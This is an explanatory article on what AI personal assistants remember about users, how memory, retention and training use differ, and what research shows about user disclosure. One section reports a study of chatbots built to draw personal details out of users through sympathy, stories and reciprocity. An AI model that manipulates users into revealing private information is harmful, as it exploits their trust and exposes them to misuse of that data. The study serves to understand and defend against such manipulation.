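# Trust, privacy and disclosure when AI personal assistants keep sensitive user histories

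## What does a personal assistant keep about its user?

AI personal assistants are conversational programs that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks for an individual user. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The first versions started each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Current versions carry facts about the user from one conversation to the next, and some can also read the user's email, calendar, photographs and browsing history. *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of memory in five assistants (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million.

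The *user history* is everything an assistant or its provider holds about one user: conversations, saved facts, browsing records and data from connected accounts. Most of it is everyday material such as recipes, spreadsheet formulas or the wording of a birthday card, but people also type in things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or lawyer.

### A letter about sick leave

Nora, an invented user, works in the accounts department of a haulage firm. In early December 2026 her doctor signs her off work for six weeks with depression. She does not know how much to tell the firm, so she opens an assistant on her phone and asks for a short letter. She explains the diagnosis and the medication, adds that her manager has made things worse, and uploads the doctor's certificate. Ten minutes later she has a letter that gives only the dates and "a medical condition".

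The records behind the letter are much fuller. They include the conversation, with Nora's messages, the certificate and every draft. They also include material she never typed. In the August 2026 version of its privacy notice for Gemini, Google (2026) listed chat summaries, "personalized insights", the model's thinking steps (the text a model produces while working out an answer), and device and browser identifiers among the data it collects.

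If memory is on, the assistant may also write a *saved memory*, a short note about Nora that it keeps after the conversation ends. Or it may use *chat-history memory*, which draws on the old conversation or a summary of it, without a separate note.

An assistant can also collect browsing records, such as Nora's search the night before for how long an employer must pay someone who is off sick. Google's notice covers Search and YouTube history that a person uses with Gemini, and the address and content of the page open in Chrome. Google's opt-in Personal Intelligence feature also links Gemini to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps and other services, though in March 2026 only adult subscribers in the United States could use it. Once Nora emails her letter and enters her next appointment in a linked calendar, the assistant can access both, even if she deletes the chat.

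### How a fact reaches a later conversation

Nora's messages almost never change the model itself. Its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same, as Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen. Within a conversation, the application sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, back to the model with each new one. With memory, the application also sends information from earlier conversations.

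When Nora mentions a fact, she can say "remember this", but usually the software chooses what to keep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries in the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers and found that users had explicitly requested only 84 of them, about 4%. The study searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so it will have missed requests worded differently, though hardly enough to explain such a low share. Most remarks are not saved. Even in conversations that produced at least one entry, ChatGPT wrote one for roughly every eleven user messages.

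The assistant then writes the memory. In the logs that Dash and colleagues studied, the model did this by calling an internal tool named "bio", which stores, updates or deletes entries. Nora's entry might read "Is on medical leave until mid-January; prefers short, formal letters." Other designs produce something less like a list. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a newer version that continually revises one broad summary. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude now files notes by topic during the chat, whereas an older version summarised conversations once a day.

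An assistant can also record mistakes about its user. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system wrongly concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. Similarly, if Nora had been writing on behalf of a brother with depression, the assistant could have recorded the depression as hers.

The application stores notes about the user in the provider's database, outside the model. OpenAI keeps saved memories separate from the chat history, so deleting one does not necessarily delete the other.

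In February Nora asks for help preparing for her annual review. The software looks for relevant stored material, often using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. Her annual review and her medical leave both concern her job, so the search may well find the note about her leave. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches the history only when the context is likely to improve the answer. With chat-history memory, which has no saved notes, the software searches past conversations or information it has extracted from them. OpenAI's example, in *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, is a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

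Finally, the application adds the retrieved text to the model's input alongside Nora's new question, where it works like any other input. The reply may mention her leave explicitly, or the leave may only influence its advice. The retrieved text can also affect what the assistant sends elsewhere, since OpenAI lets ChatGPT use remembered details to word a web search.

The companies publish little about how these steps work, so Jarin and colleagues distinguish *visible* memory, which users can inspect, from *internal* memory, which may stay hidden from them.

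### Memory, retention and training use

*Memory* is the information the assistant can use later. *Retention* is how long the provider keeps data on its servers, whether or not the assistant can still use it. *Training use* is when the provider uses conversations to improve its models. People often assume that a setting for one of these also covers the others.

Copilot has the clearest separation between conversations, memories and training. Microsoft keeps conversations for 18 months by default. Switching off personalisation erases Copilot's memories but not the conversations. A separate switch controls training, so a user can refuse training and keep memory. If Nora switches off personalisation the day after writing her letter, Copilot stops referring to her leave, but Microsoft may hold the conversation until June 2028 unless she deletes it.

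ChatGPT works similarly. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and if Nora turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from them. A separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether her chats are used for training.

Gemini's Keep Activity setting long controlled both whether chats were saved to a user's history and whether Google could train on them. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (anoni.net community, 2026), based on Google's help pages as of 8 November, reported that the setting was on by default for adults and that Google could train on their chats while it was on. Nine days later, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google was splitting the setting so that people could keep their chat history and still refuse training. Google had been keeping chats for 72 hours even when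 Keep Activity was off. Under the new rules, it keeps chats held with history off for about two months.

A *temporary chat*, also called an incognito or private chat, stays out of the visible history and out of memory, but the provider may still retain it for a time.

Training use also differs from the other two in what a person can do afterwards. Loomba and Leong note that saved information is typically kept in searchable storage, much like a conventional customer database, and the law may give users rights to see, correct and delete it. Nobody can look up Nora's sentence in a model's parameters in that way.

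### Which assistants have memory

At the end of 2026, all four leading assistants have memory, and it is on by default for most personal accounts.

| Assistant | Default on personal accounts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On, according to Jarin and colleagues | Features vary by plan and region |
| Gemini | On, according to Google at the feature's Canadian launch | Needs chat history, whose default changed in November 2026 |
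| Claude | On for Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic | Off on Team and Enterprise plans until someone enables it |
| Copilot | On wherever available, according to Microsoft | Unavailable to signed-out users and in six countries, among them Brazil and South Korea |

OpenAI does not give a default in its own guide to memory, which is why the table relies on outside researchers for ChatGPT.

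Gemini's defaults are harder to determine. In February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google was extending memory to free users everywhere except Europe, where it would come later. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the page where users review their memories works only when both Keep Activity and Memory are on. Yet McNeal reports that chat history is off by default under the November settings. If memory still depends on history, a new Gemini user would have Memory switched on but little or nothing for it to use. McNeal does not report whether existing accounts keep their earlier choice, and because the update is due to arrive over several weeks, two users may well see different defaults in December.

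Among smaller services, Jarin and colleagues list Grok and the companion app Replika as having memory on by default, but not Mistral's assistant. Users can also move their history from one company to another. Google's *Make the switch* page lets people import memories and whole chat archives from other assistants, and Anthropic has an experimental tool for importing and exporting memories.

### Sensitive information

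*Sensitive information* here means personal information whose exposure could harm or embarrass someone, such as details of their health, money, sexuality or immigration status. Article 4(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9(1) singles out a narrower group, *special-category data*, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions such as explicit consent. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The list covers Nora's diagnosis but not her salary or debts, though she might mind their exposure just as much.

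The providers' memory rules follow neither line exactly. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not save topics such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity by default, but the user can switch them on. Anthropic bars some items from memory even if the user wants them saved, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status, none of which Article 9 covers. Microsoft says Copilot does not remember "demographic or other sensitive data". OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

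All these rules cover only memory, so the conversation in which Nora named her illness stays stored under each of them. A rule about health topics also depends on the software's ability to recognise them. The European Court of Justice would probably consider "Is on medical leave until mid-January" health data, even though it looks like a fact about work. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, the court held that a web page contained health data because it mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds.

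### Contextual integrity

Who may know a fact depends on more than how secret it is. Nora's doctor and her partner both know about her depression, but that doesn't make it acceptable for her whole office to know. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built an account of privacy on this observation, first in the article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) and then in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where the person shared it. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

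Nora is both the sender and the subject of the information flow she intends. The personnel department learns that she is absent and for how long, provided it uses this information to arrange cover and sick pay. Even this norm varies by country. In Germany, the certificate for the employer does not include a diagnosis, while a British fit note normally states the condition.

Each parameter can change while the others stay the same. If the letter names the diagnosis, the type of information changes and the department learns more than it may need. If Nora writes from her work account, her employer becomes a new recipient. Microsoft tells users of its workplace Copilot that their employer may retain even a temporary chat and that an IT administrator may be able to open it, so the firm could then hold the diagnosis that the letter left out. A change of condition is harder to notice. Nora supplied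 the diagnosis to get a letter written, and training a model on it is a different purpose. The sender can also change. In February, an assistant with access to her email might draft an apology to a client for a late invoice and give her depression as the reason. The manager is a subject too, because Nora's complaint contains information about the manager, who was never asked for permission to share it.

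The theory is hard to apply to assistants because it starts from established norms, and assistants have few. A good secretary uses what they know about their boss across many tasks, but a therapist who did the same with a patient would violate professional norms. Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default, though she allows that a new practice may replace them if it better serves the purposes of the setting. But Nora uses the same text box for work, health questions and private reflection, so people can reasonably disagree about which setting she was in. The five parameters still help, because a critic who uses them has to name the part of the information flow that changed.

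### Trust and trustworthiness

Nora trusts an assistant when she is willing to depend on it with something that could hurt her. Her trust is separate from the trustworthiness of the party she depends on, and either can exist without the other. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is a poor goal, because trusting the untrustworthy does damage. She thinks people should aim to trust those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

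The "matter at hand" is important because Nora may have excellent reason to trust the assistant's grammar but none to trust it with her certificate. She also depends on both a company and its software, which can fail her in different ways. The company can break a promise, and a filter meant to keep health information out of memory can misfire even when everyone at the company acts in good faith.

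*Warranted trust* rests on good evidence that the other party will handle the information as expected. Good evidence would look different if the provider were careless. An assistant's warm tone would not, and neither would a promise on a help page on its own, though regulators can hold the company to that promise. Outside testing is better evidence because a provider with poor controls can fail the test whatever it has promised. Jarin and colleagues, for example, gave the assistants invented users with details too unusual for a model to guess, so a detail that resurfaced later pointed to stored memory.

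Distrust can also be misplaced. Microsoft advises people not to give Copilot sensitive data, including anything that might reveal their health status, if they don't want the company to use it for its stated purposes. If Nora had followed that advice strictly, she would have written to her employer without help in the first week of a depressive illness, and might have told them far more than she needed to.

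## How do people decide what to tell an assistant?

### The privacy calculus

Much research on *self-disclosure*, telling another party personal things about oneself, starts from the *privacy calculus*. On this view, people disclose when the benefit they expect exceeds the risk they perceive. The risk combines two guesses, how likely harm is and how bad it would be, so a person who follows the calculus discloses when

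B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p the perceived probability of harm and H the perceived size of that harm.

Invented numbers can illustrate Nora's decision to name her depression. She thinks the assistant needs the reason for her absence to get the letter's tone right, and a better letter is worth £20 to her. She would pay £10,000 to keep her manager from finding out, and she guesses that typing the word carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of that. The expected harm is £10, half the benefit, so she types it. If the real chance is 1 in 200, the expected harm is £50, and she has made a bad decision even though her logic was sound. The break-even point is 1 in 500 (£20 divided by £10,000), and she can't tell from her screen whether the real chance is above or below it.

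Strictly, Nora should make this calculation for every detail. The certificate adds almost nothing to a letter that gives only dates, yet it probably shows her date of birth and her doctor's name. She uploaded it because that was quicker than typing. Her complaint about her manager doesn't fit the formula, since any harm from it would fall on someone else.

People sometimes decide what to tell a chatbot by roughly weighing the benefits against the risks. For "It's a Fair Game" (2024), Zhang and colleagues examined ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 19 users of such chatbots. According to a summary in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), they found that people continually weighed privacy against the chatbot's usefulness and the effort of protecting themselves. Some accepted the risk, some edited details out by hand,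 and some avoided the task. In Nezhad and colleagues' own study, a student cut street addresses down to state and postcode, reasoning that the chatbot would still need a rough location to estimate travel times.

### Where the calculation breaks down

People who are busy with a task often don't notice privacy risks, so they can't weigh them when deciding what to share. Nezhad and colleagues gave ten computer science students a simulated version of ChatGPT and about an hour of ordinary work, such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The researchers planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the documents and did not mention that the study was about privacy. Eight students showed no sign of thinking about protection and pasted in most of what they had. Another left out some email headers at first but later stopped doing so, the last hardly used the chatbot, and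 none of the ten looked for the privacy settings.

The people in those documents were invented, which may have made the students more careless than they would be with their own contracts. But one student described the same habit outside the study: "I usually take prompts and information and just paste them". When the researchers added a panel that flagged identifiers before a message was sent, eight of the ten removed at least some, which suggests that they hadn't thought carefully about what they pasted earlier.

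Other people decided long ago and no longer deliberate. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) describes "privacy cynicism", in which users who distrust the company and see no effective way to control their data stop trying. From outside, their resignation looks like indifference. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) quotes the phrase Zhang's interviewees used for this, "you can't have it both ways".

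People who do think about what they share often have the facts wrong. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, and showed them mock-ups of common privacy settings. When asked what opting out of training does, 54% correctly answered that the company stops using the person's data in future but the model keeps what it has already learned. Another 36% believed the model would also lose those earlier patterns, and 10% thought opting out had no effect. Nearly half expected that deleting their chats would remove the learned patterns, either immediately or within days. Only 40% had heard that a developer's staff might read chats, though 91% found it plausible when asked about it. All five services compared in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reserve the right to have people read conversations.

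Mistakes like these come from people's *mental models*, their understanding of what the system does. Malki and colleagues report that many of Zhang's interviewees thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine. People who think of it this way expect it to look things up, so it won't occur to them that a model could later reproduce something they typed.

Another error comes from judging each message alone. One student in Nezhad's study thought a single type of information, such as a phone number, couldn't identify anyone. Another copied an insurance document starting just below the name, thinking that would be enough. Either may be right about a single message. But Nora's date of birth, employer and diagnosis could be nearly harmless separately and very harmful together, and her account history holds all three. The simple calculus adds up separate risks, so it leaves out the harm from combining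 details.

People can also be too cautious. Christakis argues that users who are unsure about confidentiality censor themselves or avoid the uses that would help them most. Log studies can't count these losses because logs don't include the questions users never asked.

### What raises and lowers disclosure

The need for a useful answer is probably the strongest influence. Eight of Nezhad's ten students cited relevance to the task as a reason for sharing or withholding something, making it the most common reason. Some left details in if removing them carried even a slight risk of a less accurate answer. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had sought sexual and reproductive health information often thought chatbots were riskier for privacy than search engines, period-tracking apps or doctors. They still typed in extensive personal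 details because they wanted answers that fitted their own case.

Disclosure seems less harmful to people when they don't feel judged. "People want to express themselves without being judged," says Amat Lefort, a researcher on a study of AI and emotional support (Leiden University, 2026). For many secrets, the immediate harm in telling a person is seeing the reaction on their face, which doesn't happen with an assistant.

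Anonymity is related to this but separate, and with assistants it is mostly illusory. Nora feels anonymous because nobody she knows is in the conversation, but she is signed in with her own email address. Two thirds of Malki's respondents were not at all willing to give a chatbot their contact details during a conversation. Yet most chatbots require an email address to open an account, and few respondents had used a false name or an anonymous address.

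A human-like manner seems to encourage people to disclose more, though the evidence for cause and effect is weaker than it looks. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 users, who had requested them under the GDPR and donated them. Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns (a turn is one message and its reply) when ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way, and in 20% when it did not. "Human-like" covered anything from the word "I" to expressions of sympathy. The disclosure may well have caused the human-like manner, since a person who writes about a bereavement will get more sympathy than one who asks about a spreadsheet. If the manner does affect disclosure, the effect is growing, because the share of ChatGPT's messages with such features rose from about 30% to about 60% after mid-2024. Users' tendency to address ChatGPT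 like a person stayed between 20% and 30%.

Follow-up questions may prompt more disclosure than warmth does. The women in the reproductive health study described chatbots that kept asking for more, as an attentive listener would. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in about 60% of the conversations where users took up a suggestion or question from ChatGPT, against about 40% where they declined it. Part of that gap is due to the definition, because giving ChatGPT information it had asked for counted as taking up its suggestion. Even so, questions do lead people to disclose information. Nora might never have mentioned her medication if the assistant had not asked whether she was having treatment.

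People who trust the company think harm is less likely. One student in Nezhad's study opted out of training, turned memory off, and then stopped removing names and numbers, reasoning that the company had promised and would lose a lot of money if it broke its word. Another used the same switch but doubted that it would be enough. The first student was only partly right about where the data would go, since neither setting stops a provider from keeping the conversation. Trust in an institution can also carry over to a chatbot. Malki and colleagues cite research in which older adults, usually the more worried group, were less concerned about chatbots with links to official healthcare providers. There is little evidence on how much the particular brand matters, such as OpenAI versus Google.

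### Telling a machine or telling a person

The idea that people confide more readily in machines owes much to a 2014 experiment. Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California staged a medical intake interview in which an animated figure on a screen asked about health and symptoms. They recruited 239 adults, according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*. They told half of the participants that the figure was automated and nobody was watching, and the rest that a person in another room was operating it.

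People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing and tried less to manage the impression they gave. Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs* reported that they also showed sadness more intensely and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The researchers attributed the effect to "the sense that no one is observing or judging", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

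The automated condition in 2014 combined a machine interviewer with the absence of any observer. Nora's assistant is also a machine, but a reviewer at the company may be able to read her conversation. If the absence of an observer mostly explains the 2014 result, then people who confide in an assistant for the same reason are relying on privacy they may not have.

Later experiments produced results that differ from Lucas's and from each other. In *Digital Confessions*, Croes and colleagues (2024) assigned 286 people to a human or a chatbot, each with either a more or a less empathetic style. Participants rated their disclosures to humans and chatbots as equally intimate. Self-ratings can hide a difference, though, since a confession may feel less intimate when the listener is a machine. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, November 2025) reported the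 opposite of the 2014 result. All participants talked to a chatbot, and those who believed it was a person disclosed more and found the conversation more supportive.

The setting may explain why these results conflict. People have a reason to look better than they are in a medical interview, so they disclose more when no human is listening. In a conversation about feelings, they may want someone to understand them, which makes a human listener an advantage. None of the experiments here tests this explanation directly, but the results are too mixed to assume that people generally tell current assistants more than they tell humans. Many users also don't have a human listener available. At eleven at night, Nora has no doctor free to talk, and without the assistant she might tell nobody.

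### What people disclose in practice

Early evidence from real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges with OpenAI's models. Its creators offered free access to people who agreed to share what they typed. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used commercial software to look for personal identifiers in 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per internet address. The software detected identifiers in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such software misses, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

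The 70% figure is a poor guide to how often people reveal information about themselves. Much of it consists of names, many from stories and role-play, where they may be fictional. The detector also sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses, and free access may have attracted people with unusual requests. The finding about where identifiers appear is more durable. About half of translation requests contained some, presumably because people paste in whole letters or emails.

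Donated histories avoid some of these problems, because people wrote the messages before any researcher asked for them. In the 300 histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, users revealed personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The figure was 51% for health conversations and also above half for mental health, job applications and drafting emails. Job applications and emails often require disclosure, since a covering letter, for example, has to describe the applicant's career.

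These donors were heavy users, each with at least 100 conversations, from the United States and four European countries. The share who disclosed anything personal rose from 60–70% early in the data to over 90% by 2025. This rise may not reflect growing trust, because they were also using ChatGPT for a wider range of topics, which gave them more occasions to mention something personal.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. This figure is more comparable to Karnam's 22% of turns than to Karnam's 35% of conversations, because a single personal remark is enough for a whole conversation to count. Differences between the countries may explain some of the gap between 34.5% and 22%, as may Zaman and Garimella's broader list of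 twenty categories, which includes habits and moods.

Most of the flagged material was about everyday topics. Job and education made up 25%, lifestyle 19%, and mood or personality 12%. Mental health accounted for only 1.4%, but that was still about 6,000 messages. Sexual orientation accounted for 0.1%.

The definition matters just as much for health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used histories from the same donors, so its results are not independent evidence. It found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 conversations. But about 40% of the health conversations mainly gave an age, sex or occupation as background to a question, and another quarter were about topics such as diet, exercise or sleep. Stigmatised topics (mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use) made up 8% of the health conversations, or roughly 1.7%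 of all conversations. Disclosures that the researchers rated high-risk were more common in Brazil (5.5% of conversations) than in India, Nigeria or Pakistan (3.2–3.4%). Zaman and Hoque suggest that long waits for public healthcare lead Brazilians to use ChatGPT, though they can't test this with the logs.

Nora's subject, depression, is harder to study because researchers are reluctant to collect such conversations, so Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. One language model played 240 people whose details came from a US health survey, and another played the chatbot. The researchers compared the results with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The simulated users and the real clients both revealed about nine of 21 personal attributes per conversation, but different ones. The simulated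 users indicated how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, against 27% for the real clients. The real clients more often revealed their age (88% against 47%) and their sex (86% against 25%).

Wang and colleagues report that 239 of the 240 simulated conversations exposed something sensitive about mental health, but this figure reflects the simulation at least as much as it reflects how people behave. The real transcripts are also informative, though they come from sessions with human counsellors. Clients often mention ordinary facts about their lives in passing, such as a husband or a shift at work, and those facts help to identify them.

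Apps designed for companionship attract more intense disclosures. In donated chats from one group of users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found emotional distress in 61% of the high-disclosure conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18%. Those proportions shouldn't be applied to general assistants, but some people use general assistants as companions too. When Karnam's donors used ChatGPT this way, they disclosed personal data in more than 35% of turns, nearly twice the rate for other uses.

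### The privacy paradox

People are more guarded when asked what they would disclose, and they rank kinds of information in a different order. Malki and colleagues asked their 211 respondents how willing they would be to share various kinds of information with a chatbot if the information was relevant to the task.

| Type of information | Not at all willing to share it |
|---|---|
| Personality and interests | 6% |
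| Sexual orientation | 14% |
| Health and medical history | 21% |
| Personal life and relationships | 33% |
| Contact details | 66% |
| Personal photos | 70% |
| Banking details | 93% |

These users guarded information that a thief could use, such as an email address. They shared details about their health and sexual orientation much more freely, though EU law treats both as special-category data. Most of them would not have found it strange that Nora disclosed her depression.

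On a five-point scale, 63% of respondents chose one of the top two levels of concern about a cyberattack that leaks chat histories, and 59% did so about companies selling predictions of their financial behaviour to credit agencies. Yet on average they had taken only 1.4 of the eight protective steps listed in the survey. Only 27% had ever removed sensitive details from a prompt, and 7% had opted out of having their data used for training.

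Researchers call the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behaviour the *privacy paradox*. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) concludes from earlier work that chatbot users' stated preferences conflict with their behaviour, and that even "privacy conscious" participants often reveal sensitive information indirectly. Christakis reports that a study of the same problem by Ive and colleagues (2024) found that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. He adds that even people who voice concern do not protect themselves consistently.

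Some economists and policymakers explain the gap between people's stated concern and their behaviour by concluding that they don't value privacy much, since it is easy to say you care. Others trust the stated concern and attribute the behaviour to ignorance, mental shortcuts and manipulative design. Ive's 76% supports the second explanation, because people's choices reveal little about their values if they didn't know what was at stake.

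The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects the premise that the two readings share. In "The Myth of the Privacy Paradox" (2021), he argues that the studies compare people's decisions about one risk, with particular data in a particular setting, to their views about the value of privacy in general. A person can value privacy highly and still judge that a certain disclosure is unlikely to hurt them, just as someone who cares about road safety still drives to the shops. A few such decisions therefore don't show how much people value privacy.

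Malki's survey partly supports him. Only 7% of respondents had opted out of training, but three quarters were slightly concerned about it or not concerned at all, so not opting out was consistent with their views and not a paradox. Many could not have opted out anyway, because only 29% knew that the option existed.

His argument works less well for the fear of leaks, a specific worry that people can address directly by deleting old chats or leaving details out of a prompt. Fewer than a third had done either. Ignorance explains part of this too, since only about half knew they could delete their history, but leaving out a name requires no such knowledge. Some of the gap may also come from how researchers measure attitudes. *LLMs for health* (2026), for instance, asks people to rate how likely they would be to share medical data with a chatbot in an imagined scenario. That question makes people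 think about privacy more than they would when asking a chatbot about an actual headache.

More broadly, Solove argues that managing one's own privacy becomes unworkable as the choices multiply, however much a person cares about it. He concludes that the law should regulate how companies handle data instead of giving people more choices. In the donated histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the median user had sent 427 messages. At the average rate that Zaman and Garimella found, about 147 of those would contain something personal, and a user who followed the privacy calculus would have had to estimate each time how likely harm was and how bad it would be.

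## Does an assistant that remembers lead people to disclose more?

### Disclosure invites disclosure

People tend to answer a personal disclosure with a similar one of their own. When a colleague mentions a divorce over lunch, saying nothing personal in return can seem cold. Psychologists call this pattern *reciprocity*, and it is central to social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. In their account, two people grow close by telling each other about more topics and then about more intimate ones.

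The same pattern can occur with computers. Moon (2000) found in *Intimate Exchanges* that consumers were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer when it first offered some information about itself, and when its questions moved gradually from casual to intimate. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites a similar result for chatbots from 2020, but adds that the benefits of a chatbot talking about itself depend on whether its remarks are relevant and seem appropriate.

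Reciprocity also works for chatbots designed to extract personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chat with either an ordinary chatbot or a malicious one they had designed to collect personal details. Some of the malicious chatbots just asked for details, some gave useful help first, and some offered sympathy and stories about other people. All three kinds collected more than the ordinary chatbot, up to 12.5 times more according to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025). More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of those who got a form asking for details in return for a more personalised chat.

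The sympathetic chatbots collected less than the other two malicious kinds, but people lied to them less and trusted them as much as the ordinary chatbot. The researchers compared participants' answers with records from the recruitment site and confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, four had talked to a sympathetic chatbot and 33 to one of the other malicious kinds.

These results come from single conversations with chatbots designed to draw out personal information, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use of ChatGPT or Claude. But an assistant with memory can prompt disclosure by bringing up something the user said last month, without telling a story of its own.

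### Strangers and companions

Memory could also make people more guarded. Some people tell a stranger on a train things they would keep from a friend, because they won't see the stranger again. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether a forgetful chatbot has the same advantage. Participants had two conversations on separate days, one about loneliness and one about hobbies. Half talked to a "friendly stranger" that said it would forget them, and half to a "friendly companion" that said it would remember them.

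People felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger when loneliness was the first topic. When hobbies came first, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more. This fits Moon's finding about the order of questions. People may accept being remembered once they have shared something harmless, but find it intrusive if the first topic is painful. Nora's first request to her assistant was about depression, so by this reasoning a promise to remember might have discouraged her.

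The experiment measured how people felt about disclosing, which may differ from how much they disclosed. Also, the "stranger" said it forgot conversations, but the researchers logged them for debugging and word counts, although they did not read them.

### Five days with and without memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) directly compared chatbots that had information about the user with one that had none. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, recruited 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how people show affection. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. One received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, one received a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the control chatbot had no information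 about the person.

Participants noticed the personalisation, but it made no detectable difference on most measures. Both groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and average closeness was almost the same with memory (4.18) as without it (4.16). They also described their conversations as increasingly deep and intimate, with no difference between the groups. People with the memory chatbot were no more likely to regret what they had shared, and did not find the chatbot creepier.

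To test over-reliance, the researchers asked participants to list unusual uses for a household object with the chatbot's help and told them that part of their bonus depended on plausible answers. The memory group accepted no more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions than the control group did. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, which does not suggest poor judgement.

The exception was how much people actually disclosed, measured by counting the pieces of personal information in their messages. The count rose faster with memory, by about 0.25 per session against 0.16 in the control group. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, people disclosed a little more to the chatbot that remembered them without feeling that they had.

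The evidence for this is weak. The count was an exploratory measure, and the researchers did not correct the result on its growth for the number of tests they ran. The published estimates also imply that about a third of the average gap was already there in the first session, when the chatbot had nothing to remember. The memory chatbot's instructions differed from the start, which may explain that part of the gap. But the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because the researchers designed it to detect differences somewhat larger than this one. It also lasted only five sessions, and people may use an assistant for years.

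### Eighty sessions with simulated users

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated much longer use. The researchers built 300 artificial users from anonymised records in a US Census Bureau survey. Each user had 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, citizenship, disability and household size. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and each user made 80 everyday requests to an assistant. The researchers tested four models as the assistant, two from OpenAI and two with publicly available weights.

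After every session, the assistant's model summarized what the user had said and added the summary to a record. The assistant could read this record during later conversations in the memory condition, but not in the no-memory condition. Users made identical requests in both conditions, so any difference between the records from the two conditions had to come from how the conversations went.

Every five sessions, the model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. The leakage rate was the weighted share it got right:

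Leakage = (1/N) × Σ (over users) Σ (over attributes) w × c

Here N is the number of users, w is the weight of an attribute, and c is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong guess or "undetermined". The weights add up to 1. Attributes that largely predict each other, such as personal and household income, get lower weights so that they don't dominate the score. If all the weights were equal, a record that allowed 12 correct guesses out of 24 would have a leakage rate of 50%.

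| Assistant's model | Final leakage with memory | Final leakage without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

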